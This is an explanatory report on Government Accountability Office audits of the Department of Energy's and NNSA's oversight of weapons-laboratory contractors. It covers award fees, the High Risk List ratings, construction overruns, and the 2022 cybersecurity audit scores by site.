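# Government Accountability Office findings on cybersecurity and contractor security oversight at the US Department of Energy

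## How the laboratories are run and how GAO audits them

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns the laboratories and plants that design, build and maintain the country's nuclear weapons, but contractors run them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined DOE's supervision of those contractors for more than three decades. It has kept the department's contract management on its list of high-risk federal operations since 1990. Its reports cover computer security, suppliers, insider threats, foreign visitors and the contractors' assessments of their own work. GAO can recommend changes but cannot order them.

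The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the separately organized agency within DOE that maintains the weapons stockpile, now expects the contractor at its Livermore laboratory to develop applications of artificial intelligence. GAO's findings are therefore also evidence of how well such sites could protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model.

### From the department to the subcontractor

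The contracting arrangement dates from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bomb. Gene Aloise (2012), a GAO director, told a House subcommittee in *National Nuclear Security Administration* that DOE and its predecessors have since depended on private firms, universities and others to do the research and operate the facilities. They do so under management and operating (M&O) contracts, in which the government hires an organization to run a research, production or testing establishment that the government owns or controls and that exists mainly to serve one of the agency's major programs. Federal procurement rules treat the work as long-term and as requiring expertise and continuity of staff. In 2012, according to Aloise, DOE spent 90 percent of its annual budget on M&O contracts.

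The Secretary of Energy oversees each contractor through a program office. NNSA is responsible for the weapons sites. Congress created it in 2000 after cost overruns on major projects and security problems at the laboratories, and Aloise judged twelve years later that the change had not fully resolved DOE's management problems. The Office of Science oversees laboratories that mainly do open scientific research, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Argonne in Illinois. The Office of Environmental Management handles nuclear waste cleanup.

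DOE orders apply across the department, but NNSA directives govern only NNSA and its contractors. A GAO finding about NNSA's rules is therefore not direct evidence about Oak Ridge or Argonne national laboratories, which are outside NNSA. Oak Ridge National Laboratory is easily confused with Y-12, an NNSA weapons plant in the same city that has a different operator and program office.

NNSA has eight sites. Three are national laboratories: Lawrence Livermore in California, Los Alamos in New Mexico, and Sandia, which has locations in both states. GAO classes the other five as production sites: Y-12, the Pantex Plant in Texas, the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri, the Nevada National Security Site, and NNSA's operations at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. When GAO audited their cybersecurity for *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022), seven contractors ran the eight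 sites because one company, Consolidated Nuclear Security, held a single contract for both Y-12 and Pantex. The two plants are now managed separately. NNSA's *FY 2026 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* for Consolidated Nuclear Security covers Y-12, and Pantex has its own field office. The Savannah River contract belongs to Environmental Management, and NNSA evaluates only its own share of the work there.

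NNSA's headquarters offices write policy and direct the work, partly through documents called work authorizations, of which GAO counted an average of 94 a year from fiscal 2018 to 2020. Its field offices, whose federal staff work alongside the contractor at each site, handle day-to-day oversight and check that the contractor keeps to its contract. At headquarters, the Office of Information Management is responsible for the digital security of ordinary computer systems and of operational technology, the hardware and software that control physical equipment such as machine tools, while the Office of Defense Programs is responsible for the digital security of the electronics inside the weapons.

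Below the M&O contractors are thousands of subcontractors, firms that the M&O contractors hire and that have no direct contract with the government. Some supply servers and software or help install supercomputers, others provide manufacturing equipment or weapon parts, and some have access to classified information. DOE and NNSA review subcontract costs, approve the M&O contractor's accounting and purchasing systems, and examine certain subcontracts before award for issues such as conflicts of interest. The M&O contractor is responsible for checking its subcontractors' cybersecurity, so NNSA relies on it to report whether their defenses are adequate.

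Laboratory officials have long complained that the government supervises them too closely, and in the years before Aloise's testimony they argued that prescriptive safety and security rules were harming the quality of their science. Aloise accepted that micromanagement wastes money but attributed NNSA's problems to ineffective oversight. These views conflict less than they seem to, because an agency can demand a lot of paperwork and still not know whether a control works.

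### How a security rule reaches a contractor

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires agencies to run a security program for their information systems. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets minimum requirements for those programs in its Circular A-130. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes a more detailed risk management framework and catalogue of security controls for agencies in general. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency group that the Defense Department chairs, issues detailed guidance for systems that handle classified information or form part of a weapon.

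DOE builds on this guidance in its Order 205.1C, and NNSA adds its own baseline cybersecurity rule, Supplemental Directive 205.1. The directive binds a company only because NNSA writes it into the contract. A contractor requirements document attached to the directive lists the contractor's duties, which include making sure that subcontractors comply with NNSA's cybersecurity requirements.

NIST, for example, lists nine elements that a risk management strategy should contain, including a statement of how much risk the organization will tolerate. The Committee on National Security Systems requires a review of the strategy at least once a year. DOE's order and NNSA's directive both require NNSA to record the strategy in its cybersecurity program plan, and the order also requires NNSA to update the plan annually. None of these layers exactly repeats the one above it, so an auditor has to read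 all of them to know what a site must do.

When NIST revises its guidance, a contractor may keep following the older version until NNSA has rewritten its directive and amended the contract. NNSA issued Supplemental Directive 205.1 in July 2017 and did not replace it until September 2024.

### The annual evaluation and the fee

The main recurring consequence for M&O contractors that don't meet their contract terms is financial. At the start of each fiscal year, NNSA gives each contractor an evaluation plan with a set of goals. At the end of the year, it writes a performance report, assigns ratings and decides how much of the available award fee the contractor has earned. Some DOE contracts also offer extra years of work as a reward.

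For fiscal 2026, NNSA put $59.8 million of award fee at risk for Lawrence Livermore National Security, the company that runs Livermore. It allotted 40 percent to the nuclear weapons mission and 15 percent, about $9 million, to a goal called "Mission Enablement". That goal covers cybersecurity, physical security, safety, finance, legal work, emergency management and purchasing, and cybersecurity has no separate weight within it.

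A rating of Excellent earns 91 to 100 percent of the fee, Very Good 76 to 90 percent, Good 51 to 75 percent, and Satisfactory no more than 50 percent. Unsatisfactory earns nothing. NNSA treats the dollar amounts as guidelines, and one official decides the final figure unilaterally. If that official applied the scale to each goal separately, falling from 100 to 75 percent on Mission Enablement would cost the Livermore contractor roughly $2.2 million, less than 4 percent of its total fee. Weak cybersecurity might not reduce the fee at all if good work on safety or purchasing offset it.

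NNSA counts the loss or unauthorized disclosure of Top Secret information as a "significant issue", and its definitions of the three highest ratings all require that no significant issue exist. Read literally, these definitions could limit a contractor that lost such material to at most half its fee, though NNSA also lets a good response to the incident count in the contractor's favor. The definition of a significant issue is broad enough to cover any failure to meet security requirements, but NNSA's only information-security example is a loss, compromise or disclosure. Contractors therefore seem to face more financial pressure over breaches that come to light than over weak controls that nobody has yet exploited.

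NNSA has used the fee to penalize a contractor, cutting the 2014 payment at Los Alamos after an improperly packed waste canister exploded, according to GAO's *Department of Energy's Contract Management for the National Nuclear Security Administration*. In most years the ratings are high. Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025* found mostly "Excellent" or "Very Good" ratings, with fees near or above 90 percent. These ratings are weak evidence of either good or poor security, because each one covers many kinds of work and draws partly on what contractors report about themselves. GAO has recommended that NNSA make it easier to trace a rating to the expectation behind it. NNSA agreed but had not fully done so when GAO reviewed its work authorizations.

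### How a GAO audit works

GAO starts an audit when Congress mandates it, a committee requests it, or the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, decides to do one. A classified annex to the Senate committee report on the fiscal 2020 defense authorization act contained a provision for the 2022 cybersecurity audit, and GAO also received a request for similar work. GAO began the audit in March 2020 and published the report in September 2022.

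GAO's *Agency Protocols* (2019) describes the audit procedure. GAO notifies the agency and holds an opening meeting to explain its questions and the records and people it will need. After collecting and analyzing evidence, it holds a closing meeting, where officials can correct errors of fact. It then sends the agency a draft report and generally allows 7 to 30 days for comment. In the published report, GAO notes whether the agency agrees and gives its own position on any disagreement. Within 180 days, the agency must send Congress and GAO a written statement of what it has done or plans to do about the recommendations.

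GAO's auditors follow the government auditing standards, or "Yellow Book", which govern their own conduct, including how much evidence they need to report a finding. They judge the agency against other criteria, usually a law, federal guidance or the agency's own rules. For the 2022 audit, GAO drew six foundational practices from OMB, NIST and Committee on National Security Systems documents, then rated NNSA and its contractors on a five-step scale from "fully implemented" to "not implemented".

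In that audit, GAO measured NNSA against its own policy, which requires it to review each supplemental directive every three years. NNSA had gone nearly five years without completing a review of Supplemental Directive 205.1, and the text had fallen behind NIST's guidance and DOE's requirements. NNSA officials blamed a lengthy internal process of review, comment and approval, along with recent changes among the people involved. They had first expected to issue a revision by December 2020 and then moved the date three times. In GAO's view, the delay left federal employees and contractors without clear and current expectations. GAO recommended that NNSA promptly finish the revision and review the directive at least every three years thereafter, and NNSA agreed.

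GAO later marked the recommendation "Closed – Implemented", meaning that it judged NNSA to have carried it out. GAO based that judgment on the new version of the directive, which NNSA issued in September 2024, two years after the audit. The second half of the recommendation cannot be assessed yet, because the first three-year review of the new version, which will show whether NNSA has corrected the practice that led to the finding, is not due until September 2027. GAO's rules still allow the closure, since an agency may either implement a recommendation or take action that in substance meets its intent. GAO also closes recommendations that events have made irrelevant.

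GAO can sue an agency to obtain records, but not to enforce its recommendations. If an agency withholds a record, the Comptroller General can make a formal written request, report the refusal to the President and Congress, and then sue in federal district court, subject to narrow exceptions. To get its recommendations adopted, GAO relies on publicity and on Congress, which controls DOE's budget and can turn a recommendation into law. In 2019 GAO recommended that DOE add explicit criteria on managing subcontractors to its annual evaluations. DOE partially agreed, but in April 2022 it still held that its existing guidance was sufficient. GAO's 2022 letter *DOE Priority Recommendations* listed a 2015 recommendation about the use of contractors' self-assessment systems as still open.

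Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from GAO's audits. GAO distributes classified reports only to people with the right clearance and a need to know, although it generally publishes their titles. Its public database leaves out any recommendation that the audited agency deems classified or sensitive. The agency that supplied the information also reviews GAO's draft reports, at GAO's request, to decide their classification. A lack of public findings about a laboratory's classified network is therefore poor evidence that the network is sound.

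### GAO and the Inspector General

DOE also has its own auditor, the Office of Inspector General, which is part of the department but independent of its management. GAO belongs to the legislative branch. Both follow the Yellow Book and audit M&O contractors. Inspector General audits are often narrower than GAO's. One from March 2026 examined whether the contractors at Kansas City and Los Alamos had classified their subcontracts according to federal procurement rules, and found that they generally had. GAO more often compares all the sites or examines whether NNSA's system of oversight works. GAO's investigators refer possible crimes they find to the Inspector General, the Justice Department or another law enforcement body.

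The two offices meet periodically to avoid duplicating each other's work. Because they publish separately, a count of GAO reports understates how often auditors have visited a site.

### Kinds of evidence

GAO classifies its evidence as physical, documentary, testimonial or analytical. Its 2022 cybersecurity audit relied mainly on documents and interviews, so a rating of "fully implemented" means that a contractor's paperwork covered every element of a practice. The rating does not show whether an intruder could have got into the network, which would take a different method to determine. Contractors also assess and report on their own performance through assurance systems. *DOE Contracting* (2026), a GAO study of DOE's cleanup sites, found that the department judges whether these systems are effective without having defined "effective", which weakens the evidence about them.

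| Kind of evidence | What GAO does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Scores DOE's progress on a broad management problem | Too coarse to describe any one laboratory |
| Document audits | Compares policies and plans with federal guidance | A complete plan does not prove that staff follow it |
| Interviews | Asks officials and contractors what they do and why | People may be mistaken or defend their own record |
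| Network tests | Probes a laboratory's systems for weaknesses | Covers the systems in scope at one date, and ages quickly |
| Breach reviews | Reconstructs what went wrong in known incidents | Misses breaches that nobody detected |
| Checks on self-assessment | Examines how DOE uses contractors' reports on themselves | Depends on what contractors notice and choose to report |

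## The High Risk List and what its ratings measure

GAO's broadest judgment of DOE is a set of ratings in its High Risk List, which it publishes every two years. The list covers operations that GAO considers especially exposed to fraud, waste, abuse and mismanagement, or badly in need of reform, and has included DOE's contract management since 1990. GAO's reasons for the DOE entry are mostly about money, schedules and the number of federal staff, so the "high risk" label is not a finding that the weapons laboratories are insecure. GAO lists federal cybersecurity separately.

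### Why GAO listed DOE's contracts

GAO began the list after scandals at the Departments of Defense and Housing and Urban Development, when it looked for other programs with weak internal controls or financial systems. By the end of 1992 it had identified 17, including DOE's contracting. GAO's *Energy Management* (1992) attributed the problem mainly to DOE's long-standing practice of covering nearly all its contractors' costs while supervising their work too little.

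GAO's *Department of Energy Contract Management* (1992) traces the practice to the Manhattan Project, when the government gave contractors wide latitude to attract them to dangerous and uncertain work. The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the weapons complex after the war, wanted to keep its contractors, so it left them almost independent under a "philosophy of least interference" and wrote contracts that relieved them of nearly all financial risk. Secrecy limited outside scrutiny. DOE inherited the arrangement unchanged, and in fiscal 1991 it paid about $15.6 billion of its $19 billion procurement budget to 35 management and operating contractors.

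About 70 percent of the M&O contracts lacked standard clauses that other agencies used to protect the government. One contract required DOE to repay a contractor $420,000 for money and materials that the contractor's employee had stolen. At Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado, a DOE review board found 30 significant deficiencies and recommended paying no award fee. DOE managers then raised the score and paid $1.7 million. Four employees in DOE's Albuquerque office oversaw the finances of seven M&O contractors that received about $4.1 billion a year.

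GAO used a few security failures to illustrate the same weakness. The contractor at Livermore could not account for 10,000 of its 600,000 secret documents on nuclear weapons and laser technology, and DOE's reviews of the contractor's controls had not caught the problem. The missing documents may have been misfiled or destroyed rather than stolen, so the figure measures record-keeping more directly than leaks. DOE's Inspector General had also found inaccuracies of 52 to 88 percent in the weapons laboratories' reports of the nuclear materials they had on hand. DOE's field offices had left these inventory assessments to the contractors and had generally accepted them without question.

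DOE's oversight of subcontractors was also weak. It did not monitor a firm that was designing and making containers for nuclear waste, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected 24 of the containers after the prime contractor had paid more than $8 million. DOE eventually paid about $14 million for 15 acceptable containers, roughly the price the prime contractor had agreed to pay for 52.

DOE had begun to respond by 1992. It wrote a rule that made profit-making contractors liable for costs they could have avoided, and required that at least 51 percent of the award fee depend on environmental, safety and health performance. GAO welcomed the changes but expected them to take years, and noted that DOE still set the fees largely by subjective judgment. In January 1999 GAO found that DOE had not always carried out reforms that others had recommended and had been slow to act on some, and it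 kept the department on the list.

### How the entry narrowed

GAO has since narrowed the entry twice. According to the 2019 edition, *Department of Energy's Contract and Project Management*, GAO removed the Office of Science in January 2009 in recognition of its progress, leaving NNSA and the Office of Environmental Management. In February 2013, after DOE had improved its management of smaller projects, GAO limited the entry to those two offices' contracts and major projects, defined as projects estimated to cost $750 million or more.

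GAO has also changed the entry's title, which was "contract management" in 2015, "contract and project management" in 2019 and "acquisition and program management" in 2025.

The Office of Science's laboratories, such as Oak Ridge and Argonne, have therefore been outside the entry since 2009. GAO removed them because contract management had improved, which is not evidence that their computer networks were secure. NNSA's continued listing is also not evidence that Livermore's network is weaker than Argonne's.

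### The five criteria and DOE's ratings

To leave the list, an agency has to satisfy five criteria, which GAO defines on its *High Risk List* page:

- **Leadership commitment:** top officials strongly support fixing the problem.
- **Capacity:** the agency has the people and resources to fix it.
- **Action plan:** a corrective plan defines the root cause and the solutions, and provides for substantially completing them.
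- **Monitoring:** a program exists to check independently that the corrections work and will last.
- **Demonstrated progress:** the agency can show that it is carrying out the corrections and resolving the problem.

GAO rates each criterion as met, partially met or not met. The table gives DOE's ratings in five editions of the High Risk List. The 2017 row is inferred from GAO's 2019 statement that only the rating for demonstrated progress had changed since 2017, and that it had improved.

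| Edition | Offices rated | Met | Not fully met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | NNSA and Environmental Management | Three criteria, including demonstrated progress | Two criteria |
| 2015 | NNSA and Environmental Management | Leadership commitment | Partially met: action plan. Not met: capacity, monitoring, demonstrated progress |
| 2017 | NNSA and Environmental Management | Leadership commitment | Partially met: action plan, monitoring. Not met: capacity, demonstrated progress |
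| 2019 | NNSA and Environmental Management | Leadership commitment | Partially met: action plan, monitoring, demonstrated progress. Not met: capacity |
| 2025 | NNSA alone | Leadership commitment | Partially met: capacity, action plan, monitoring, demonstrated progress |

The fall from three criteria to one between 2013 and 2015 partly reflects the change of scope. GAO's *Department of Energy's Contract Management*, the 2015 edition of the entry, attributes the 2013 rating for demonstrated progress largely to DOE's handling of projects below $750 million, which GAO had just removed from the entry. In 2015 GAO judged progress on the major projects alone, and DOE was struggling to keep most of those within their cost and schedule estimates.

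GAO criticized DOE more strongly in its 2015 explanation of the action plan rating. DOE had written a corrective plan in 2008 and identified six more barriers in 2010. It declared in 2011 that it had dealt with most of the root causes, and reported in 2012 that it had fully or partly completed its work on the six barriers. In December 2014, a DOE working group drafted 21 more recommendations. GAO said DOE repeatedly announced corrections, declared them successful and then found that it needed more. It suspected that DOE had never correctly identified the causes.

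By 2019 GAO saw some improvement at NNSA. NNSA had put stronger oversight clauses into new contracts and had reopened one multibillion-dollar contract to competition early after two instances of poor performance. Its cost estimates had also improved. GAO judged that DOE's $17.2 billion estimate for a plant in South Carolina to dispose of surplus weapons plutonium substantially met best practices, and the finding contributed to DOE's decision to cancel the plant in October 2018.

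In 2019 GAO still rated capacity as "not met" because NNSA and Environmental Management had too few people to oversee the work. By 2025 it rated NNSA's capacity as partially met. This may reflect an improvement at NNSA, but the 2019 rating also covered Environmental Management, which had its own staffing problems.

### The construction projects behind the ratings

GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) provides the most detailed current evidence about NNSA's contract management. It reviews 28 construction and equipment projects that each cost $100 million or more, 16 of which had an approved baseline, meaning a formal commitment on cost and completion date. By June 2025, those 16 were a combined $4.8 billion over their original cost baselines, compared with $2.1 billion in GAO's 2023 review, and their combined delay had grown from 9 years to 30.

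The 30 years is the sum of the delays on all the projects. Two buildings of the Uranium Processing Facility at Y-12 account for about 12 of those years because GAO counts a delay of roughly six years for each, although they are being built at the same time. They also account for $3.8 billion, or almost 80 percent, of the extra cost. The other 14 projects are about $1.0 billion over budget and 18 years late combined. The 2023 and 2025 totals cover somewhat different sets of projects, since five of the 18 in the earlier review were finished and NNSA approved baselines for three new ones.

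The total is too low in other respects. GAO counted six of the 16 projects as still meeting their original baselines, but NNSA was already revising the baselines of three, and the other three had only recently begun to report performance. The total also leaves out 12 projects that have no baseline to exceed yet. NNSA's preliminary estimate for the main plutonium building at Savannah River was $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion, but its fiscal 2026 budget request indicated the cost might exceed $22 billion. The estimate for a lithium plant at Y-12 could rise from at most $1.5 billion to more than $6 billion.

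The lower threshold of $100 million has little effect on the total overrun. About $4.2 billion of it comes from the three overrunning projects that started with baselines above $750 million: the two uranium buildings and an X-ray machine for plutonium experiments in Nevada.

NNSA officials and documents attributed the overruns to weak project management by M&O contractors, poor work by the vendors and subcontractors they supervise, and higher prices. On the uranium buildings, the contractor forecast costs and schedules badly and replanned the work so often that the changes masked its performance. It also left incentives and penalties out of key subcontracts, and services and equipment arrived late. NNSA had carried out 19 of 20 corrective actions by July 2025, but independent reviewers still had significant concerns about the project's system for measuring its progress.

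These failures matter for security because NNSA also relies on M&O contractors to tell it whether subcontractors' computer defenses are adequate. If a contractor's reports can obscure the state of a multibillion-dollar building, they could also obscure the state of a subcontractor's network. But NNSA eventually finds out about a cost overrun because it has to pay the bill, while a weak network may cause no visible trouble even after someone breaks in.

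GAO excluded NNSA's information technology purchases, including its supercomputers, from the overrun figures because DOE manages them under a different order and does not record them in the same detail in its project database. The evidence that best supports the DOE entry today therefore does not cover the machines a laboratory would use to train or run a large AI model.

### Whether "high risk" means insecure

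The entry can reasonably be read as a warning about security. GAO created it because DOE did not know enough about what its contractors were doing, and cited the missing documents at Livermore as one example. Two of the criteria, capacity and monitoring, cover abilities NNSA would need to oversee cybersecurity as well as construction. A shortage of people qualified to supervise building projects may extend to network supervision.

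But the ratings do not measure computer security. In explaining its five ratings in 2019, GAO discussed staffing, cost estimates, contract clauses and the cleanup of nuclear waste, and it did not mention computer security. NNSA could meet all five criteria by delivering its buildings on time and on budget, without improving its network defenses. Different staff handle construction and network security under different rules, so either could go well while the other went badly.

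GAO added information security to the High Risk List as a separate area in 1997 (*High-Risk Series*, 1997). The current entry, "Ensuring the Cybersecurity of the Nation", covers the whole government and privately owned critical infrastructure. *High-Risk Series* (2025) reports that GAO had made 4,387 recommendations in this area since 2010, and that agencies had yet to fully implement 764 of them. The count does not show how many were DOE's.

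Two other entries also relate to the laboratories' security. One is the government-wide process for granting security clearances, which GAO found had improved since 2023. The other is the protection of technologies critical to national security, which GAO marked as unchanged. Neither entry rates DOE, and the list does not rate the security of individual laboratories.

### What a rating every two years can show

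The ratings are most useful for tracking a management problem over a long period. Since 2015, GAO has consistently credited DOE's leaders with commitment but found that the department had not finished the work, a pattern that a single audit could not establish. Removal from the list is also a realistic prospect, since GAO has removed or narrowed about 53 percent of all the areas it has ever listed.

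The ratings are much less informative over short periods, because a project portfolio can get considerably better or worse and still be rated "partially met." In 2025 GAO marked the DOE entry as unchanged since 2023, even though in December 2024, shortly before GAO's cut-off date, DOE had approved new baselines for the two uranium buildings that together added $3.8 billion to their original cost.

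GAO published the latest edition in February 2025 and considered only what agencies had done by the end of the previous Congress in early January. The ratings predate the current administration and its March 2025 instruction to revise who may approve projects. They also leave out later staffing changes. Environmental Management lost about a third of its staff, going from 1,272 employees in fiscal 2023 to 856 in fiscal 2025, according to a May 2026 Nuclear News article about a later GAO report. GAO had already found the office's capacity inadequate. In July 2026 GAO still cited the February 2025 edition as the current one. If GAO keeps to its two-year cycle, the next edition will appear in early 2027.

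### DOE's record on GAO's recommendations

GAO also measures how often agencies do what it recommends. In *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a July 2 letter to the Secretary of Energy, GAO's acting head reported that DOE had implemented 73 percent of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, compared with 77 percent for the whole government. GAO waits five years before calculating the rate to give agencies time to act, so the rate reflects their response to old findings.

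DOE's rate is four percentage points below average, a small gap that is not evidence of unusual resistance. The rate covers every subject on which GAO audits the department, from oil reserves to nuclear waste, and an easy change to a guidance document counts as much as a difficult reform. By December 2025, NNSA had fully addressed 13 of 21 earlier recommendations (62 percent) on its major projects, where the problems are old and expensive.

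DOE had 270 open GAO recommendations in June 2026. GAO gave 24 of them priority status, which it reserves for recommendations that could significantly improve government operations, for instance by saving large sums or reducing a high-risk problem. DOE had 27 priority recommendations in June 2024 and 30 in April 2025. Between April 2025 and the 2026 letter, DOE implemented five, and GAO removed priority status from two and added one.

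Cybersecurity was more prominent in the earlier letter. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) sorted the 30 recommendations into eight areas, one of which was insider threats and cybersecurity risks. GAO also reported that DOE had implemented three priority recommendations since June 2024, partly by revising its order on insider threats and issuing a revised cybersecurity policy, which appears to be the NNSA directive of September 2024.

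The 2026 letter has three headline areas: modernizing the nuclear weapons complex, paying for environmental cleanup, and managing energy security and programs. GAO mentions cybersecurity only once, as one of the government-wide high-risk areas that affect DOE. Some of the difference is due to format. The newer letter is shorter and gives a few examples instead of sorting all the priority recommendations by subject, so a cybersecurity recommendation could still be among the 24. Even so, the headline areas suggest where GAO most wanted the Secretary's attention in 2026, and the sums involved help explain why. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost to DOE of nuclear modernization at $295 billion over ten years, and the department's share of the government's environmental liability was $538.6 billion.

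## The 2022 audit of NNSA's cybersecurity program against federal standards

Unlike GAO's high-risk ratings, its 2022 audit measures part of the computer security at the weapons sites. GAO checked whether NNSA and its seven contractors had the plans, assigned roles and strategies that federal guidance expects. They had most of these for ordinary computer systems, but NNSA had far fewer for factory equipment and the electronics inside weapons. NNSA agreed with all nine of GAO's recommendations, and GAO has since closed them as implemented. GAO mostly accepted new directives and plans as proof, so the closures are better evidence about NNSA's rules than about the security of its networks.

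### What GAO examined

Over two and a half years, GAO's auditors collected policies, plans, organization charts, strategies and risk assessments from NNSA and the contractors. They compared these documents with federal guidance and shared their initial results with officials and contractor representatives, who could supply missing evidence or explain gaps. They also held semistructured interviews at all eight sites and read cybersecurity assessments by DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments.

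Federal guidance sets out some steps for a whole organization and others for each individual system. GAO took its six foundational practices from the organization-wide steps and examined none of the steps for individual systems. An organization should:

1. Assign the roles and responsibilities for managing cybersecurity risk.
2. Keep a risk management strategy that covers how much risk it will accept and how it will assess and respond to threats.
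3. Write cybersecurity policies and plans and keep them current.
4. Assess risks across the whole organization and update the results.
5. List the security controls that individual systems can "inherit". A central team that handles security incidents, for example, can protect many systems, so each system's owner does not have to set up a separate one.
6. Keep a continuous monitoring strategy, a plan for checking on an ongoing basis that controls across the organization still work.

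GAO rated each practice by how many of its elements the evidence covered. "Fully implemented" meant all of them, "substantially" more than half, "partially" about half, "minimally" fewer than half, and "not implemented" none.

NNSA divides its computing into three environments. Traditional IT includes office computers, cloud services and the supercomputers that help design weapons. Operational technology includes factory machines and building systems such as fire suppression. Nuclear weapons IT is the electronics inside a warhead or bomb, and the versions NNSA uses for testing and training. GAO scored the contractors only on traditional IT because NNSA had not yet written guidance for them on managing risk in the other two environments.

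### The scores for traditional IT

The table gives the scores as of May 2022. Pantex and Y-12, which then had a single contractor, share a row.

| Organization | 1. Roles | 2. Risk strategy | 3. Policies and plans | 4. Risk assessment | 5. Inherited controls | 6. Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA | Full | Full | Partial | Full | Full | Partial |
| Kansas City | Partial | Full | Full | Full | Full | Minimal |
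| Livermore | Substantial | Full | Full | Full | Full | Substantial |
| Los Alamos | Substantial | Substantial | Full | Full | Full | Substantial |
| Nevada | Substantial | Full | Full | Full | Full | Minimal |
| Pantex and Y-12 | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Substantial |
| Sandia | Substantial | Substantial | Full | Full | Full | Substantial |
| Savannah River | Full | Partial | Full | Full | Full | Partial |

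No organization had fully implemented all six practices, though the contractor for Pantex and Y-12 came closest. NNSA fell short on policies because it had not kept its baseline directive up to date, and on continuous monitoring because its strategy was incomplete.

GAO's ratings depend on what an organization had written down. NIST recommends a designated representative, who handles daily risk management on behalf of the official who authorizes systems to operate. Someone held that job at Livermore, but the contractor's cybersecurity plan did not describe the duties, so GAO rated the contractor "substantially implemented". Nobody held the job at Savannah River in February 2022, yet GAO rated that contractor "fully implemented". The ratings are defensible, since the contractor writes the plan and NNSA fills the post, but they do not show which site managed risk better.

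Other gaps were more substantial. Kansas City's documents left out four key roles, and the contractor had not named a senior official accountable for risk management. Its representatives blamed limited money and staff and expected to fix the problem by the end of 2022. Neither Sandia's nor Los Alamos's strategy fully explained how the contractor would assess risks, and Los Alamos's also lacked a complete plan for responding to them.

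Savannah River's strategy contained every element in NIST's guidance, but the contractor had not reviewed it for more than five years. The guidance for national security systems calls for annual reviews. The contractor's representatives said that DOE's Office of Environmental Management, which manages the document, did not require them. The contractor offered a March 2022 report as evidence that it had corrected the problem, but GAO found that the report was an assessment of the site's risks, not a review of the strategy.

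All seven contractors scored "fully implemented" on risk assessment. The risks they identified reveal more about the sites than the scores do.

| Site | Top cybersecurity risks | Date of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Kansas City | Reporting incidents on time; following supply-chain risk procedures | October 2020 |
| Livermore | Keeping networks segmented; paying to replace equipment that vendors no longer support | July 2020 |
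| Los Alamos | Scanning regularly for vulnerabilities; configuring computers consistently | July 2020 |
| Nevada | Multi-factor authentication; network segmentation | July 2020 |
| Pantex and Y-12 | Recruiting and keeping skilled staff; responding to incidents | December 2020 |
| Sandia | Insiders; natural disasters; skilled, well-funded attackers | January and December 2020 |
| Savannah River | Detecting unauthorized transfers of information; training staff to handle spills of sensitive information | April 2019 |

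These entries are risks, not confirmed failures. Nevada's entry, for example, does not show that its staff logged in with a password alone. The lists were also one and a half to three years old when GAO finalized its scores. Still, several contractors that earned the highest rating for assessing risk named basic controls as a top concern. Sandia earned the same rating with a list of general threats. The rating is evidence that a contractor had assessed its risks, but it does not show how serious they were or whether the contractor had reduced them.

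In a September 2020 assessment, NNSA noted that contractors were not reviewing and updating their risk documents as Supplemental Directive 205.1 required. By then NNSA had not reviewed the directive itself for more than three years.

### Continuous monitoring

Every organization fell short on continuous monitoring. NIST's guidance lists seven elements for the strategy:

- supply-chain risk
- monitoring requirements for the whole organization
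- the minimum frequency for checking each control
- the approach to assessing controls over time
- how staff will carry out those assessments
- what they must report and who receives the reports
- approval by a senior official responsible for risk

These elements let an organization tell whether a control that worked when it approved a system still works months later. If a strategy sets no minimum frequency, one team might check a control weekly and another once a year, and the organization would have no rule for deciding whether yearly checks are enough.

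| Organization | What the strategy lacked |
|---|---|
| NNSA | Supply-chain risk, organization-wide requirements, the assessment approach, and reporting requirements |
| Kansas City and Nevada | Everything except organization-wide requirements |
| Savannah River | Supply-chain risk and how to carry out assessments; no update in over two years |
| Livermore | Supply-chain risk and organization-wide requirements |
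| Los Alamos | How to carry out assessments, for example of controls that software cannot check automatically |
| Pantex and Y-12 | Supply-chain risk |
| Sandia | Supply-chain risk |

NNSA's April 2021 strategy dealt mainly with individual systems. It lacked four elements because NNSA was not using the December 2018 version of NIST's guidance, which added steps for preparing the whole organization. NNSA officials blamed competing priorities and limited resources, including staff time spent responding to audits.

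Supply-chain risk was the most common omission from the monitoring strategies. Six of the seven contractors left it out, and so did NNSA. The gap was less serious at Livermore, Sandia, Savannah River, and the contractor for Pantex and Y-12, which covered supply-chain risk in their purchasing or supplier procedures, and at NNSA, which covered it in its general risk strategy. GAO objected that these organizations had not carried it over into their monitoring plans, since a check at the time of purchase would miss an approved supplier that later became a risk. GAO cited the SolarWinds breach, in which Russian intelligence compromised a software company and used its network management product to get into several federal agencies.

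The contractors at Kansas City and Nevada each gave the auditors a policy or plan, along with status reports and monitoring data, and argued that together these amounted to a strategy. GAO disagreed, saying that monitoring does not replace a document that defines which checks should happen, how and how often. The "minimally implemented" rating therefore does not mean that the two sites had stopped monitoring their networks. GAO's objection is still strong, because without a defined plan neither the contractor nor NNSA could easily notice a missed check.

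Kansas City's contractor expected to finish a strategy by September 2022. Nevada's representatives first said they had no plans to write one, but after reading GAO's draft report they agreed to produce a plan with all seven elements.

GAO inferred from the missing elements that NNSA was likely to lack a clear understanding of its security and that the gaps would limit its response to new threats. The audit did not identify any intrusion that went unnoticed because the strategy was incomplete.

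### Operational technology

NNSA officials estimated that the sites had more than 200,000 unique pieces of operational technology, about 46,000 of them at Kansas City. NNSA had not fully implemented any of the six practices for this equipment. It was managing the equipment under policies it had written for ordinary computers, although NIST recommends and DOE requires a tailored approach.

Control engineers, rather than IT staff, usually run machine controllers, which may lack password protection, encryption or error logging. A site may have to protect such a machine in some other way, for instance by putting it on a separate part of the network.

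NNSA began an initiative on the problem in the fall of 2018, and in September 2021 officials still described it as in its "inception" phase. They had surveyed managers to identify each site's most important equipment, trained staff and written a guidebook on assessing risk. They had no overall plan for later work, including when contractors would receive guidance.

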